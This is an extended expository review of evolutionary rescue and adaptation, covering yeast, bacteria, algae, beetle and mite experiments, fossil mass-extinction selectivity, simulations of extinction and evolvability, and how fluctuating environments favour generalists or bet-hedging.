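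Orr and Unckless found fewer rescues in simulations where crowding slows growth, because most rescuing mutations arise while the population is still dense. But the death of the old type also frees food and space for the new one. A stronger shock can therefore leave less time for a rescuing mutation to arise but help it spread once it exists. Uecker and colleagues say it is unclear in general which effect is larger.

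### Yeast in lethal salt

In 2009, Bell and Gonzalez tested directly whether populations can adapt before they die out. They put hundreds of yeast populations of different sizes into salt concentrations that would normally kill them. A liquid-handling robot made it practical to test so many, which was necessary because estimating the chance of extinction requires many repetitions. Population sizes fell and then recovered in the predicted U shape, in some cases within 25 generations.

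Larger populations survived more often. Chevin and Bridle attribute this to a rare resistant type already present in the stock from which Bell and Gonzalez founded all the populations. A larger sample was more likely to include it. Bell and Gonzalez estimated the frequency of resistant cells from the shape of the recovery curve and, separately, by growing cells on plates, and the two estimates agreed. They also predicted that rescue would become unlikely below the size at which a population would contain about one resistant cell. If one cell in a million were resistant, that size would be about a million cells.

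So the yeast that survived did so largely because of what the founding stock contained, as we would expect from the model. Uecker and colleagues list other studies, of bacteria, yeast, algae and beetles, in which populations with more genetic variation were more likely to survive. In one, flour beetle populations went extinct more often in a difficult environment if their ancestors had passed through a period of very low numbers, which reduced their genetic variation.

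A high mutation rate can also help a population recover. Gifford and colleagues exposed populations of *E. coli* to antibiotics after varying their share of mutators, cells that mutate faster because their DNA repair is defective. Populations with more mutators were more likely to evolve resistance, and a model built on measured mutation rates closely reproduced the results. In Lenski's flasks, however, mutators lost the most unused abilities. Defective DNA repair can thus increase the damage from a long stable period and improve the chance of recovering from a shock.

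Bell and Gonzalez returned to yeast in 2011 with groups of populations spread along a gradient of salt. The environment deteriorated at one of three rates. Some populations were isolated, some exchanged cells locally, and others exchanged them across the whole group. Gradual deterioration and local exchange favored adaptation. Then came a further, abrupt deterioration, and the frequency of rescue depended both on how fast conditions had worsened before and on how much the cells had moved. (Whether earlier stress itself prepares a population is a separate question.)

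Movement helped especially when lethal conditions followed a long period without change. Local exchange in this experiment moved yeast cells one step up the salt gradient, so cells adapted to moderate salt could reach slightly saltier places. A population with a long stable history can therefore still receive useful variants from neighbors that lived under other conditions. Models with only two levels of stress have predicted that global movement helps more than local movement, contrary to the yeast results. Uecker and colleagues suspect that these models leave out the need to collect several mutations along the gradient.

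Most such experiments use microbes, and Chevin and Bridle warn against simply extrapolating the results to larger organisms. Microbes have enormous populations, which makes useful mutations much more likely. The stress also often only slows their growth, and the main threat comes from the regular dilution, as it did for the bacteria on D-serine. Populations of mammals or trees have far fewer individuals and far fewer generations in which to adapt.

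### Gradual and sudden change

The pace of change can decide whether a population survives. In an experiment Dallinger published in 1887, single-celled organisms survived rising temperatures only if the temperature rose slowly enough. Later experiments on viruses, bacteria, yeast and algae also found better survival when changes were slower or smaller. One reason is that more individuals stay alive for longer, which gives a useful mutation more chances to arise. Trained agents don't die out, so gradual curricula must work for them in some other way.

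Lindsey, Gallie and colleagues (2013), in *Evolutionary rescue from extinction is contingent on a lower rate*, found a second reason. They grew hundreds of populations of *E. coli* and raised the concentration of the antibiotic rifampicin slowly, at a moderate rate or suddenly. Extinction was more common when the concentration rose faster. In the genes known to give resistance, survivors of the slow and moderate treatments often had several mutations, but under sudden exposure only single mutations gave protection.

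The researchers then engineered bacteria with each mutation on its own. Some mutations helped at low concentrations but could not save a population at the highest one. However, they allowed a later mutation to give resistance to the full dose. The University of Washington quotes Benjamin Kerr, in whose laboratory the work took place, as saying that this two-step path "is not available" to a population suddenly exposed to the high concentration.

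A rough calculation shows why the intermediate step matters. Suppose each of two mutations arises once in ten million cell divisions. Both will arise together about once in a hundred trillion divisions, far too rarely to save an ordinary culture. But if the first mutation lets cells grow at a moderate dose, its carriers can multiply into the millions, and the second then has a good chance of arising in one of them. A sudden change kills the carriers of the first mutation before they can multiply.

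Doctors use the same principle against pathogens. A pathogen treated with several drugs at once may need several mutations together to survive. Uecker and colleagues report that this approach has succeeded against HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, but that it's not clear whether combinations are always better than single drugs.

However, gradual change does not always lead to better adaptation. Wageningen University's *Gradual changes in the environment delay evolutionary adaptations* describes an experiment by Florien Gorter and colleagues, who grew baker's yeast for about 500 generations with cadmium, nickel or zinc. The metal concentration rose gradually in some populations and was high from the start in others. The populations under gradual change adapted later, but both groups reached the same final fitness. Gorter notes that one might intuitively expect a slower increase to leave the yeast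 better adapted.

The two experiments measured different things. Lindsey and colleagues used doses that could wipe out a population, so the pace of change affected which populations survived. Gorter's yeast must have tolerated the high metal concentration from the first day, since it had 500 generations to adapt. If a population can survive the initial shock, a sudden change may do it little long-term harm, and it starts adapting to the final conditions sooner. Travisano's bacteria on maltose likewise reached similar fitness after very different starts. But Uecker and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Zhou and Zhang in which populations ended up fitter after gradual change.

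Slow change can even eliminate the genotypes a population needs to survive. Guzella and colleagues showed in 2018 that genotypes suited to high stress may disappear while conditions are still only mildly stressful, because other genotypes do better then. A sudden change would have favored them while they were still present. Gradual change thus helps most when survival requires a series of new mutations that each work at an intermediate level of stress. It can do harm when a genotype that copes with the final conditions already exists but does badly under intermediate ones.

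### Evidence from wild populations

To show that evolution rescued a wild population, researchers have to document genetic change and establish that the population would have died out without it. The second part is hard because nobody can observe the same population both with and without evolution. Uecker and colleagues illustrate the problem with 100 imaginary populations, 90 of which survive when they can evolve and 60 when they cannot. Evolution saves 30 populations, which is three quarters of the 40 that would otherwise have died but only a third of the 90 survivors. No one could tell which survivors it saved.

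The answer also depends on how long the populations are observed. Evolution may only delay an extinction, and every population that survives one change will eventually face another. In *Quantifying the probability of evolutionary rescue*, Yamamichi (2026) therefore proposes comparing the extinction times of many evolving and non-evolving populations, which would show how the effect of evolution changes over time. This is possible in models and laboratory experiments, but field biologists seldom have enough populations to compare.

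Chevin and Bridle describe further obstacles to showing that evolution saved a population. Researchers need to follow the population for many generations, and the weather or other conditions may improve in the meantime and cause the recovery. The low point may also be too brief to notice. Poor adaptation doesn't always make a population shrink, either. In a Dutch population of great tits, laying eggs at the wrong time substantially reduced the number of young. The population did not decline, because the surviving young faced less competition and were more likely to join the breeding population the next year. If the birds had later evolved a better laying date, it would have been wrong to credit evolution with saving them.

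The best evidence outside the laboratory comes from diseases and pests, because people try to drive them extinct and often monitor the result. Uecker and colleagues point to U-shaped curves in cancers under treatment and in the amount of HIV in patients. They describe a similar pattern in Germany during the Covid pandemic, when restrictions made the circulating variant decline while the more transmissible alpha variant grew. In each case, researchers could track both the decline of the old type and the rise of the new one. These populations are very large, though, and according to the theory, large populations are the most likely to recover.

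The evidence is weaker for plants and animals. The review *Evolutionary rescue in a changing world* (2014) reported that unequivocal cases of evolutionary rescue in the wild were rare, and Chevin and Bridle still considered the direct evidence limited in 2025. A better-known candidate is the Tasmanian devil, which has evolved resistance to a contagious facial cancer. Researchers have used models to estimate the devils' extinction risk with and without that evolution, but Uecker and colleagues say that some uncertainty remains even in cases that look clear.

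A newer possible example of recovery through evolution is the scarlet monkeyflower, a wildflower of the western United States. *Can evolution keep up with climate change?* (Cornwall, 2026) reports that it kept pace with a severe drought. *Meet the flower whose evolution is outpacing climate change* (Trent, 2026) reports that some populations can evolve fast enough to survive drought, and that researchers had not documented this in the wild before. This is probably the strongest case so far for a wild plant, but it concerns only some populations of one species.

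The mountain jewelflower has fared worse, even though the species lives in a wide range of conditions, from hot foothills to snowy mountains across much of California and Oregon. YubaNet's *A Native California Wildflower Isn’t Keeping Up with Climate Change* (2026) describes research from the University of California, Davis, in which plants in the mountains struggled to survive both summers and winters. Variation elsewhere in a species helps a local population only if the useful variants can reach it in time.

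Some conservation plans for corals protect only cool reefs, as refuges from warming seas. In the models that Uecker and colleagues review, corals go extinct if they cannot evolve, but at least some reefs persist if the corals have enough heritable variation. Larvae from warm reefs, which are already adapted to heat, can drift to cooler reefs as those warm up. These results support protecting both warm and cool reefs and keeping them connected. Nobody yet has good estimates of how much useful genetic variation each reef contains, so it is uncertain how well this would work.

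## Does surviving one shock prepare a population for the next?

The survivors of a shock are sometimes tougher than their ancestors. *The effect of selection history on extinction risk during severe environmental change* (Lachapelle, Colegrave and Bell, 2017) cites an experiment in which *E. coli* that evolved under heat stress became resistant to the antibiotic rifampicin without being exposed to it.

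A shock can change a population in at least four ways, and only some of them make it tougher. The survivors may have *specific tolerance*, which protects them only against the stress they survived. They may have *general tolerance*, which also helps against stresses they have never experienced. The population has probably lost variation, because types that could have coped with some other change died. Its evolvability may also have risen or fallen, for instance because mutators became more common. These effects can oppose one another, so a population might be better able to survive the first day of a new shock but less able to adapt over the following months, or the reverse.

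### Algae with three histories

Lachapelle and colleagues worked with *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*, a single-celled green alga. Some of their lines had grown in the light on a standard medium since 1997, about twenty years by the time of the test. About a decade into that period, researchers founded 2,880 new lines from three of these and put them in the dark with acetate as food. Only 241 survived. In 2011 the researchers started 96 more lines from forty of the survivors, returned them to the light without acetate, and raised the salt concentration step by step. Ten of those lines now live in water about as salty as the sea.

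This gave three histories to compare: benign, dark, and dark followed by salt. From each, Lachapelle and colleagues took five lines and four spores per line. They grew each spore into a culture and tested it three times in each of six environments. The lines had evolved in three of these, and the other three were new to all of them: the herbicide atrazine, copper sulfate, and acid at pH 4. They diluted each culture twentyfold every week. The table gives the share of cultures that died out.

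| Test environment | Benign history | Dark history | Dark, then salt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard medium in the light | 0% | about 25% | 0% |
| Dark, with acetate | 67% | 0% | 70% |
| Salt | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Atrazine (new) | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| Copper (new) | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Acid (new) | 72% | 85% | 88% |
| The three new stresses together | 24% | 39% | 29% |

The algae tolerated the specific stress they had adapted to. Every dark-history culture survived in the dark, and only the salt-adapted lines had any survivors in salt. But the lines that had moved from darkness to salt lost their tolerance of the dark. They did no better there than algae that had always lived in the light, although their ancestors had survived a change that killed more than nine lines in ten. The dark-history lines had also become worse at living in the light without acetate, and about a quarter of their cultures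 died in the medium their ancestors came from.

Algae with stressful histories died out more often under the new stresses. The difference between extinction rates of 24% and 39% was statistically significant (P = 0.003), but the difference between 24% and 29% was not (P = 0.28). Lachapelle and colleagues conclude that selection in stressful environments tends to raise the risk of extinction in new ones.

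That conclusion is tentative, partly because the 39% is an estimate. All three new stresses were tested in lit medium without acetate, which by itself killed some of the dark-adapted algae. The researchers subtracted those deaths, assuming that the two kinds of harm add up. Much of the excess also came from one line, which lost all twelve of its cultures in atrazine, all twelve in acid and three in copper. Without that line, the figure for lines with a dark history is 30%, close to the figure for lines that had already been through two shocks.

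The significance test also treated the 180 cultures from each history as independent, although they came from only five lines. A second analysis, of how soon cultures died, accounted for differences between lines and spores. It gave P = 0.064 for the dark history and P = 0.048 for darkness followed by salt, so only the second comparison remained significant, and barely.

The experiment gives better reason to doubt that a stressful history made the algae tougher in general, though here too most of the evidence comes from a single environment. Every culture with a benign history survived atrazine and copper, so cultures with other histories could not have survived better there. Only the acid was harsh enough to show a survival advantage, and the lines with stressful histories did somewhat worse in it.

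Lost variation and evolvability played little part in this test. Each culture grew from a single spore, so its cells were genetically identical except for any mutations that arose in about four generations of growth. Most of the cultures that died out did so within five weeks. The cultures therefore started with almost no rescuing types and had little time to produce new ones. The test mainly compared how well existing types tolerated the new conditions, including through any phenotypic plasticity.

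This design also cannot separate the effect of the number of past shocks from the effect of their type. Darkness began suddenly, while salt increased gradually, and Lachapelle and colleagues acknowledge that sudden adaptation may have left the dark-history lines with greater disadvantages.

### More of the same stress, or a different one

Preparation should work best when the second shock is a stronger version of the first. Gonzalez and Bell tested this in *Evolutionary rescue and adaptation to abrupt environmental change depends upon the history* (2013), using hundreds of populations of two closely related yeasts. They kept the populations for about a hundred generations in salt concentrations the yeasts could survive, some mild and some harsh, then moved them all to 150 grams per litre, which was lethal to their ancestor.

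They expected the harsher histories to help, because a mutation that is useful in moderate salt should often be useful in lethal salt too. In baker's yeast, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, rescue was indeed more frequent after higher salt. In *Saccharomyces paradoxus* it was less frequent. (Lachapelle and colleagues give the two species the other way round when they cite this result.)

The fitness of the survivors suggests why prior stress might help or hurt. In both species, fitness was highest in large populations that had lived in little salt and in small populations that had adapted to a lot of it. A large population produces more mutations. A strain that already tolerates high salt produces fewer if the stress keeps its numbers down, but it needs less further change to survive the lethal dose. The net effect of prior stress may depend on which advantage is greater in a given species, though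 this alone would not explain why two such similar yeasts differ.

The details of the first stress matter even more when the second is of a different kind. Lachapelle and colleagues describe an experiment by Lagator and others, who selected *Chlamydomonas* in one of three herbicides and then exposed the survivors to the other two in turn. The earlier selection improved survival, reduced it or made no difference, depending on which herbicide came first.

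Samani and Bell (2016) looked for general tolerance more directly. Many organisms have a general stress response, a set of defences that they switch on against many kinds of harm, so Samani and Bell reasoned that yeast with a long history of starvation might be better prepared for other stresses. On first exposure to unrelated stressors, however, the starved populations went extinct more often than populations that had lived with plenty of food. The starved populations that survived were then more likely to undergo evolutionary rescue.

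So the same history made the yeast worse at coping using the genes it already had, but apparently better at evolving. The second result is harder to interpret because it concerns only populations that survived the initial exposure. More of the starved populations had already died, so the survivors among them may have been unusually sturdy. The algae experiment agrees with the first result, but it cannot be compared with the second because its cultures had so little opportunity to evolve.

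Lachapelle and colleagues report one possible sign of greater evolvability. Among the algae that survived the new stresses, cultures with a history of darkness varied most in how densely they grew, nearly twice as much as those with a benign history. But almost all of that variation came from differences between lines in how they responded to different environments, so an isolated population couldn't draw on it.

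### What a fall in numbers does by itself

Most shocks both impose a new stress and kill many individuals. In *Population demographic history and evolutionary rescue* (2023), Olazcuaga, Lincke and colleagues separated these effects by reducing the numbers of red flour beetles without exposing them to any stress. They started with a large, genetically mixed population on wheat flour. They reduced some populations to two beetles for one generation and six for the next (an intermediate bottleneck), and others to two beetles for both generations (a strong bottleneck). All then had six generations on good food to recover their numbers.

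Biologists often measure genetic variation as *heterozygosity*, the chance that an individual carries two different versions of a gene. If *N* is the number of breeding individuals, heterozygosity *H* is expected to change from one generation to the next according to

H(next) = H(now) · (1 − 1/2N)

Two beetles therefore pass on three quarters of the original heterozygosity. If the second generation also has only two beetles, it passes on three quarters of that, or 56% of the original. If it has six, it passes on 69%. The population doesn't regain the lost heterozygosity as its numbers recover, and it even loses a little more. Thousands of beetles descended from two founders still have only the gene versions those two carried, plus a few new mutations.

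Olazcuaga and colleagues then put 100 beetles from each population on a poor diet of corn flour for six generations. The diverse populations came directly from the large population, which had never gone through a bottleneck.

| | No bottleneck | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected heterozygosity at the start | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Populations tested | 23 | 23 | 34 |
| Populations extinct | 0 | 5 | 8 |
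| Growth rate of survivors on corn flour | 2.57 | 1.70 | 1.87 |

The growth rate is the number of offspring per parent at the end of the experiment, under standard conditions. Bottlenecks made extinction more likely and left the surviving populations less well adapted. The strong bottleneck was hardly worse than the intermediate one, perhaps because it exposed some harmful gene versions to selection, which removed them. The experiment could also have missed a modest difference.

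Inbreeding may explain part of the result. Descendants of two beetles are close relatives, so they more often inherit the same harmful gene version from both parents, which reduces their growth in any environment. Olazcuaga and colleagues could not separate this effect from the shortage of useful variants, but they cite a study of the least killifish by Klerks and colleagues, in which bottlenecked populations responded only half as fast to selection for heat tolerance. Klerks and colleagues held those populations at a fixed size, so shrinking numbers during the test could not have caused the slower response.

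Population size and variation affect survival more consistently than past stress does. In a review of experiments on evolutionary rescue, Bell (2017) describes the effects of abundance, variation and dispersal as pronounced and repeatable. In the simulations in *Environmental pleiotropy and demographic history direct adaptation under antibiotic selection*, the chance of rescue also depended on past bottlenecks and on the time spent without the drug. Whether resistance was helpful or harmful without the drug affected how fast the survivors grew, but not the chance of rescue.

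### Survivors of mass extinctions

The fossil record offers a test on a much larger scale. In ordinary times, a wide geographic range protects marine animals from extinction, since a local disaster is unlikely to reach all their populations. Jablonski argued in 1986 that the traits that protect species in ordinary times did not help at the end of the Cretaceous, 66 million years ago, or in other mass extinctions. Lineages survived those events better if they were widespread as a whole, even if each of their species had a narrow range. A lineage could therefore lose a useful adaptation for reasons unrelated to its usefulness, and to succeed in the long term it had to be lucky enough to have traits suited to both ordinary times and mass extinctions.

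Later work with much larger databases supports part of this. *Reduced strength and increased variability of extinction selectivity during mass extinctions* (Monarrez, Heim and Payne, 2023) analyzed 6,562 genera from five classes of seafloor animals. In ordinary times, genera with narrow ranges had a higher risk of extinction in all five classes. During the five great mass extinctions, this relationship weakened in bivalves and gastropods, and it was no longer significant in trilobites and two classes of brachiopods, which are shelled animals that resemble clams. The change is uncertain in both brachiopod classes, however, because a model with the same rule at all times fitted their data best. *Selectivity of mass extinctions*, a review, also finds that a wide range helped in at least some mass extinctions, though much less than in ordinary times.

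That leaves open whether the survivors of one mass extinction had traits that would protect them in another. Foster, Allen and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on the victims and survivors of one event and applied it to another in *How predictable are mass extinction events?* (2023). They used the extinctions at the end of the Permian, Triassic and Cretaceous periods and described each genus by traits such as its diet, shell mineral and living depth in the sediment.

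Each model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen genus that died out as being at greater risk than a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.72 and 0.80 on other genera from the same extinction, but only 0.53 to 0.61 in four of the six tests on a different extinction. The two models applied to the end-Permian event scored 0.69 and 0.70. A few kinds of animals dominated the seas before that event, and they fared badly in all three extinctions.

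Some traits that were a liability in one extinction were an advantage in a later one. Animals that built massive carbonate skeletons with little physiological control were vulnerable at the end of the Permian but generally survived the end of the Cretaceous. Thirty-one groups of animals, each defined by a shared combination of traits, were present before all three extinctions. Only six of these groups had the same tendency each time, either to survive or to die out.

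One large group, made up of brachiopods and bryozoans, did lose a smaller share of its genera in each successive extinction, perhaps because earlier events had removed its most vulnerable members. But about 50 million years separate the first two extinctions and about 140 million the last two, and both the animals and ocean chemistry changed in between. These data show that survival in one mass extinction is a poor guide to survival in another, but not whether the survivors were tougher for the first thousand years afterward.

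*Mass-extinction*, by Newman and Roberts, suggests that the species alive after a large extinction might be more vulnerable as a group. In their simulations, a large extinction reduces competition, and species that would normally lose out can establish themselves. These newcomers then disappear in the next moderately bad period, so a series of smaller extinctions follows the large one. Newman and Roberts see a similar pattern in the fossil record. Because the newcomers account for the later losses, the survivors of the first event need not have become weaker.

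### When random extinctions increase evolvability

Lehman and Miikkulainen (2015), in *Extinction Events Can Accelerate Evolution*, used simulations to test whether catastrophes could benefit evolution even if no adaptation protects against them. Their simpler model is a grid of 401 by 401 niches, or possible ways of life. Each organism occupies one niche and has an evolvability, which here means the probability that its offspring will move to a neighboring niche. Offspring inherit this probability with occasional small changes. Each niche holds a limited number of organisms, and no outsider can enter a full one.

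In runs that start from a single organism, evolvability rises at first because lineages that move more often reach empty niches sooner. Lehman and Stanley had already found this effect of limited niches in *Evolvability Is Inevitable*. After about 2,000 generations the grid is nearly full, moving brings no further advantage, and average evolvability levels off. In other runs, Lehman and Miikkulainen removed all organisms outside five randomly chosen niches, at intervals of 1,000 to 4,000 generations. Evolvability then kept rising, and rose most when extinctions were most frequent.

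The random choice of survivors does not itself favor evolvable lineages. A lineage that occupies a tenth of the niches can expect to hold a tenth of the five that survive. The advantage comes afterwards, when the grid is empty and lineages race to fill it. On a flat grid, one that advances twice as fast in every direction covers four times the area in the same time. It is then also less likely to disappear in the next extinction. If it holds a share *p* of the occupied niches, the chance that at least one of them survives is about

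1 − (1 − p)⁵

This is 41% for a lineage that holds a tenth of the niches and 97% for one that holds half. Without extinctions, the race to fill niches ends when the grid is full, but each extinction restarts it.

Lehman and Miikkulainen then evolved neural networks to control simulated robots. One robot drove through a maze, and the other had to walk on two legs without falling. A robot's niche was the square of the floor where it finished, out of 400 squares for the maze and 1,600 for the walker. To estimate a network's evolvability, they made 200 mutated copies of it and counted how many different squares the copies reached. Extinctions came every 300 to 900 generations and again spared only five niches.

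After 5,000 generations, evolvability was higher in every version with extinctions than in the version without them. Populations also refilled empty niches faster after later extinctions than after earlier ones. The robots performed significantly better on both tasks with an extinction every 600 generations. The best walker evolved with extinctions every 300 generations and went almost twice as far as the best one evolved without them.

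The maze and the floor stayed the same throughout, so these extinctions were not shocks that lastingly changed conditions. The robots became better at a constant task and produced more varied offspring, which might help them in a new environment, but Lehman and Miikkulainen did not test that. They acknowledge that they exaggerated the severity and frequency of extinctions. Milder extinctions also raised evolvability in the simpler model, but by less.

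These results are compatible with those from the beetles, which were less able to adapt after a severe bottleneck. The beetles had only six generations to recover before facing the corn flour, far too few for mutation to replace the lost variation. The robots had at least 300 generations between extinctions, and their populations could spread into hundreds of empty niches. They also reproduced by copying with mutation, in a simulation without inbreeding.

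The benefit also depends on having many niches. If there were only five, an extinction that spared five would change nothing, and if there were only one, a lineage would gain nothing by diversifying. *Enhancing Divergent Search through Extinction Events* (2015) compares two kinds of evolutionary algorithm: divergent search, which favors behavior that differs from what the population already does, and convergent search, which favors progress toward a single goal. Extinctions increased evolvability under divergent search but brought no similar benefit under convergent search.

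## When varying environments produce generalists

Surviving one shock gives a population little protection against a different one. A population should fare better if conditions change back and forth many times, because every lineage then has to live through all of them. Biologists have long expected such variation to favor generalists, based on how populations grow.

### Why one bad generation matters so much

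If a type leaves w₁ offspring per individual in one generation and w₂ in the next, its numbers change by a factor of w₁ × w₂. Its long-run growth per generation is therefore the *geometric mean* of its fitness:

G = (w₁ · w₂ · … · wₙ)^(1/n)

The table applies this to the two tolerance curves from the worked example at the beginning, a specialist with a width of 2 °C and a generalist twice as wide and half as high. Suppose a specialist at the optimum temperature leaves four offspring, and every second generation experiences temperatures 6 °C above the optimum.

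| | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Offspring at the optimum | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| Offspring at 6 °C above it | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary (arithmetic) mean | 2.02 | 1.32 |
| Change in numbers over both generations | × 0.18 | × 1.30 |
| Geometric mean | 0.42 | 1.14 |

In a varying environment, the specialist leaves more offspring on average, but its population shrinks by four fifths every two generations while the generalist's grows. *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* explains that arithmetic and geometric mean fitness are equal in constant conditions. The type with the higher peak fitness then wins.

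The geometric mean determines the outcome only if conditions change often enough. McEnany and Good (2026) point out in *Rapid evolution can select for fitness tradeoffs in fluctuating environments* that selection works as it would in a constant environment when each condition lasts long enough for a new mutation to spread through the whole population. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* cautions that the geometric mean cannot predict by itself when playing safe is the better strategy, because the spread of growth rates around the average also matters.

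### Three ways to be a generalist

The generalist in the table has *broad tolerance*: it keeps the same form and does acceptably in both conditions.

Phenotypic plasticity is an alternative if a cue gives advance warning. *Evolutionary tipping points in the capacity to adapt to environmental change* (Botero, Weissing and colleagues, 2015) mentions a water flea, *Daphnia cucullata*, that grows a protective helmet only if it lives alongside predatory fish. The helmet lasts for life and is a disadvantage where there are no predators.

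A plastic organism depends on its cue. Suppose that the cue and the temperature both vary around zero with a variance of 1, and that *P* is the correlation between them. If an organism sets a trait to *b* times the cue, the average squared mismatch between the trait and the temperature is

1 − 2bP + b²

The mismatch is smallest when *b* equals *P*. An organism should follow a perfect cue fully, ignore a useless one, and respond weakly to a poor one. If it fully follows a cue with a correlation of 0.3, its mismatch is 1.4, compared with 1.0 if it ignores the cue.

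Without a usable cue, a lineage can still produce offspring of several kinds, some of which will suit whatever conditions come. According to *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty*, desert annuals do this by keeping some seeds dormant even when conditions are good. Suppose each germinating seed leaves ten seeds in a wet year and none in a dry one. If all of a plant's seeds germinate, its lineage ends in the first dry year. If half stay dormant and survive, the lineage multiplies by 5.5 in a wet year and by 0.5 in a dry one, so it multiplies by 2.75 over one wet and one dry year.

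Biologists call this *bet-hedging*, which means accepting a lower arithmetic mean fitness in return for a higher geometric mean. The diversifying form is to produce several kinds of offspring, while the conservative form is to give all offspring the same safe traits. By this definition, the generalist with the wide tolerance curve is a conservative bet-hedger.

### How speed and predictability decide between them

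Botero and colleagues simulated all of these strategies together to find out which would evolve. Each population had 5,000 individuals that lived for five time steps while the temperature rose and fell in a regular cycle. An individual's genes determined how much insulation it produced and whether a cue about the coming temperature affected that amount. They also determined whether it could readjust later in life, and whether it developed at random into one of two forms. Individuals left fewer offspring the worse their insulation matched the temperature, and plasticity slightly reduced the number further. Botero and colleagues varied the length of the cycle and the reliability of the cue, and ran every combination 100 times, for 50,000 generations each time.

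| Speed of change | Cue | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, within a lifetime | Reliable | Plasticity throughout life |
| Slower | Reliable | Plasticity during development only |
| Fast, within a lifetime | Unreliable | One fixed form, suited to average conditions |
| Individuals experience only part of a cycle | Unreliable | Two forms, produced at random |
| Very slow | Unreliable | One fixed form that evolves along with the temperature |

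In most combinations, the same strategy evolved in nearly all repetitions. In the last row, the population remained a specialist and kept evolving to follow the temperature, always slightly behind it. When the temperature stayed constant, the populations evolved a fixed form that matched it, with no plasticity.

Experiments on algae support the role of predictability, though its effect can be small. In *Reduced phenotypic plasticity evolves in less predictable environments*, Leung, Rescan and colleagues (2020) exposed 32 lines of the salt-tolerant alga *Dunaliella salina* to randomly changing salinity for 500 generations. Lines evolved less plasticity in cell shape and structure where salinity was harder to predict, mostly when populations were growing slowly. A study of 25 populations of the same species over 200 generations, *Experimental evolution of environmental tolerance, acclimation,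 and physiological plasticity*, found that the average salinity and its variance changed the optimum and width of the tolerance curve, while predictability had a significant but weak effect.

*Emerging Adaptive Strategies Under Temperature Fluctuations in a Laboratory Evolution Experiment* (Lambros, Pechuan-Jorge et al., 2021) compared regular with random switching in 24 populations of *E. coli* that alternated between 15 and 43 °C. A strain counted as a generalist if it had come to grow faster at both temperatures. Generalists were more common after regular switching, but the result is borderline (p = 0.054), and regularity may not have been the cause. Under the regular regimes, the temperature changed only once a culture had reached a certain density, so the bacteria had to grow at both temperatures, whereas under the random regime they only had to survive until the next switch.

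### Yeast under salt and copper

The largest of these experiments followed 448 lineages of brewer's yeast for about 500 generations. In *Fluctuating selection facilitates the discovery of broadly effective but difficult to reach*, Fasanello, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave each lineage its own barcode, a short DNA sequence that identifies its descendants, and put two lineages in each of 224 cultures. Half the cultures were exposed to salt and half to copper. Some were kept at a constant concentration of 0, 40 or 80% of the dose lethal to their ancestors. For the others, the concentration alternated daily between 0 and 40%, 20 and 60%, 40 and 80%, or 0 and 80%.

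Every day the researchers moved a thousandth of each culture to fresh medium, which allowed about ten generations of growth. After 50 days they let the lineages compete against a reference strain, with and without the chemical, and counted barcodes to see which lineages had become more common.

A long period in constant conditions made yeast more specialized in the salt experiment, but hardly at all in the copper experiment. Yeast that had evolved without salt did worse than its ancestors at 80% salt, and yeast that had evolved at 80% salt did worse without it. But yeast that had never been exposed to copper often became better at growing in it, and yeast adapted to 80% copper did about as well without copper as its ancestors did. Most lineages that had evolved at a constant 40% of either chemical did no worse than their ancestors at 0 or 80%.

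Fasanello and colleagues plotted each lineage from alternating conditions by its fitness gain without the chemical against its gain at 80%. They then drew a straight line between the average specialists for the two conditions. A lineage on this line has the fitness expected from a simple compromise between the two specialists, while one below it has lost additional fitness by being a generalist. The table counts lineages from all four alternating regimes and treats those within about 2.2% fitness of the line as not clearly different from it.

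| Position relative to the line | Salt | Copper |
|---|---|---|
| Below (extra cost) | 58 of 105 (55%) | 46 of 88 (52%) |
| No clear difference | 30 of 105 (29%) | 34 of 88 (39%) |
| Above (extra benefit) | 17 of 105 (16%) | 8 of 88 (9%) |

(The article prints the share of copper lineages with a cost as 82%, but 46 of 88 is 52%.)

So a little over half of the lineages gave up performance for breadth. In copper, a trade-off between the two conditions cannot be the whole explanation, because the copper specialists showed hardly any trade-off. Fasanello and colleagues think the generalists had probably adapted more slowly, since a lineage that spends every other day without copper is under selection for copper tolerance only half the time. If they are right, part of the generalists' disadvantage would disappear with time.

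Some lineages became generalists that could beat specialists in the specialists' own conditions. The last row of the table is best read as an upper limit on how many did, because a lineage can lie above the line without meeting this stricter standard. The line also runs through the *average* specialist, and some specialists were better than average. Even so, the result contradicts the idea that a generalist must be second best everywhere. Fasanello and colleagues suggest that alternating conditions may help such generalists evolve. A mutation that looks like the best next step in constant conditions can lead a lineage away from a better combination, and it is less likely to spread if it does harm every other day. They did not test this explanation.

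Roundworms have also become generalists without an extra loss of fitness. Dutilleul, Réale and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptation costs to constant and alternating polluted environments*, exposed populations of *Caenorhabditis elegans* to uranium, salt, or the two in alternate generations for 22 generations. The alternating populations did as well as or better than the single-pollutant populations on both pollutants. But worms adapted to pollution were less fit than unexposed worms when returned to clean conditions, which their recent ancestors had not experienced.

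### When alternation fails

The wheat curl mite, a tiny crop pest, shows that the effect of alternating environments depends heavily on which environments alternate. In *Effective specialist or jack of all trades?*, Skoracka and colleagues kept ten lines on wheat, ten on barley and ten that switched between the two every three generations. After 45 generations, the alternating lines grew better on barley than the ancestral mites and no worse on wheat. They also grew better than the single-host lines on plants that none of the lines had met. After two weeks on smooth brome, a wild grass, they had about 24 times as many mites as the wheat lines and 2.4 times as many as the barley lines. On rye, which the researchers tested after 60 generations, the ratios were 1.4 and 1.9.

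The alternating lines were broader but less productive than the specialists. On wheat, they left about 46% fewer mites than the wheat lines. On barley, they did not differ from the barley lines at generation 45, but by generation 60 they left about 24% fewer mites. The specialists had continued to improve, so a shorter experiment would have missed the difference on barley.

When researchers alternated wheat with brome instead, the mites died out. *A sink host allows a specialist herbivore to persist* reports that they lasted longer than mites on brome alone but never became able to use both plants. When they had a choice, the mites tended to move from brome to wheat, which reduces selection for living on brome. The switches were probably also too frequent, since adapting to a very poor environment is easier when each period there is long. Alternating environments can only select for generalists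 if the population survives the worst of them.

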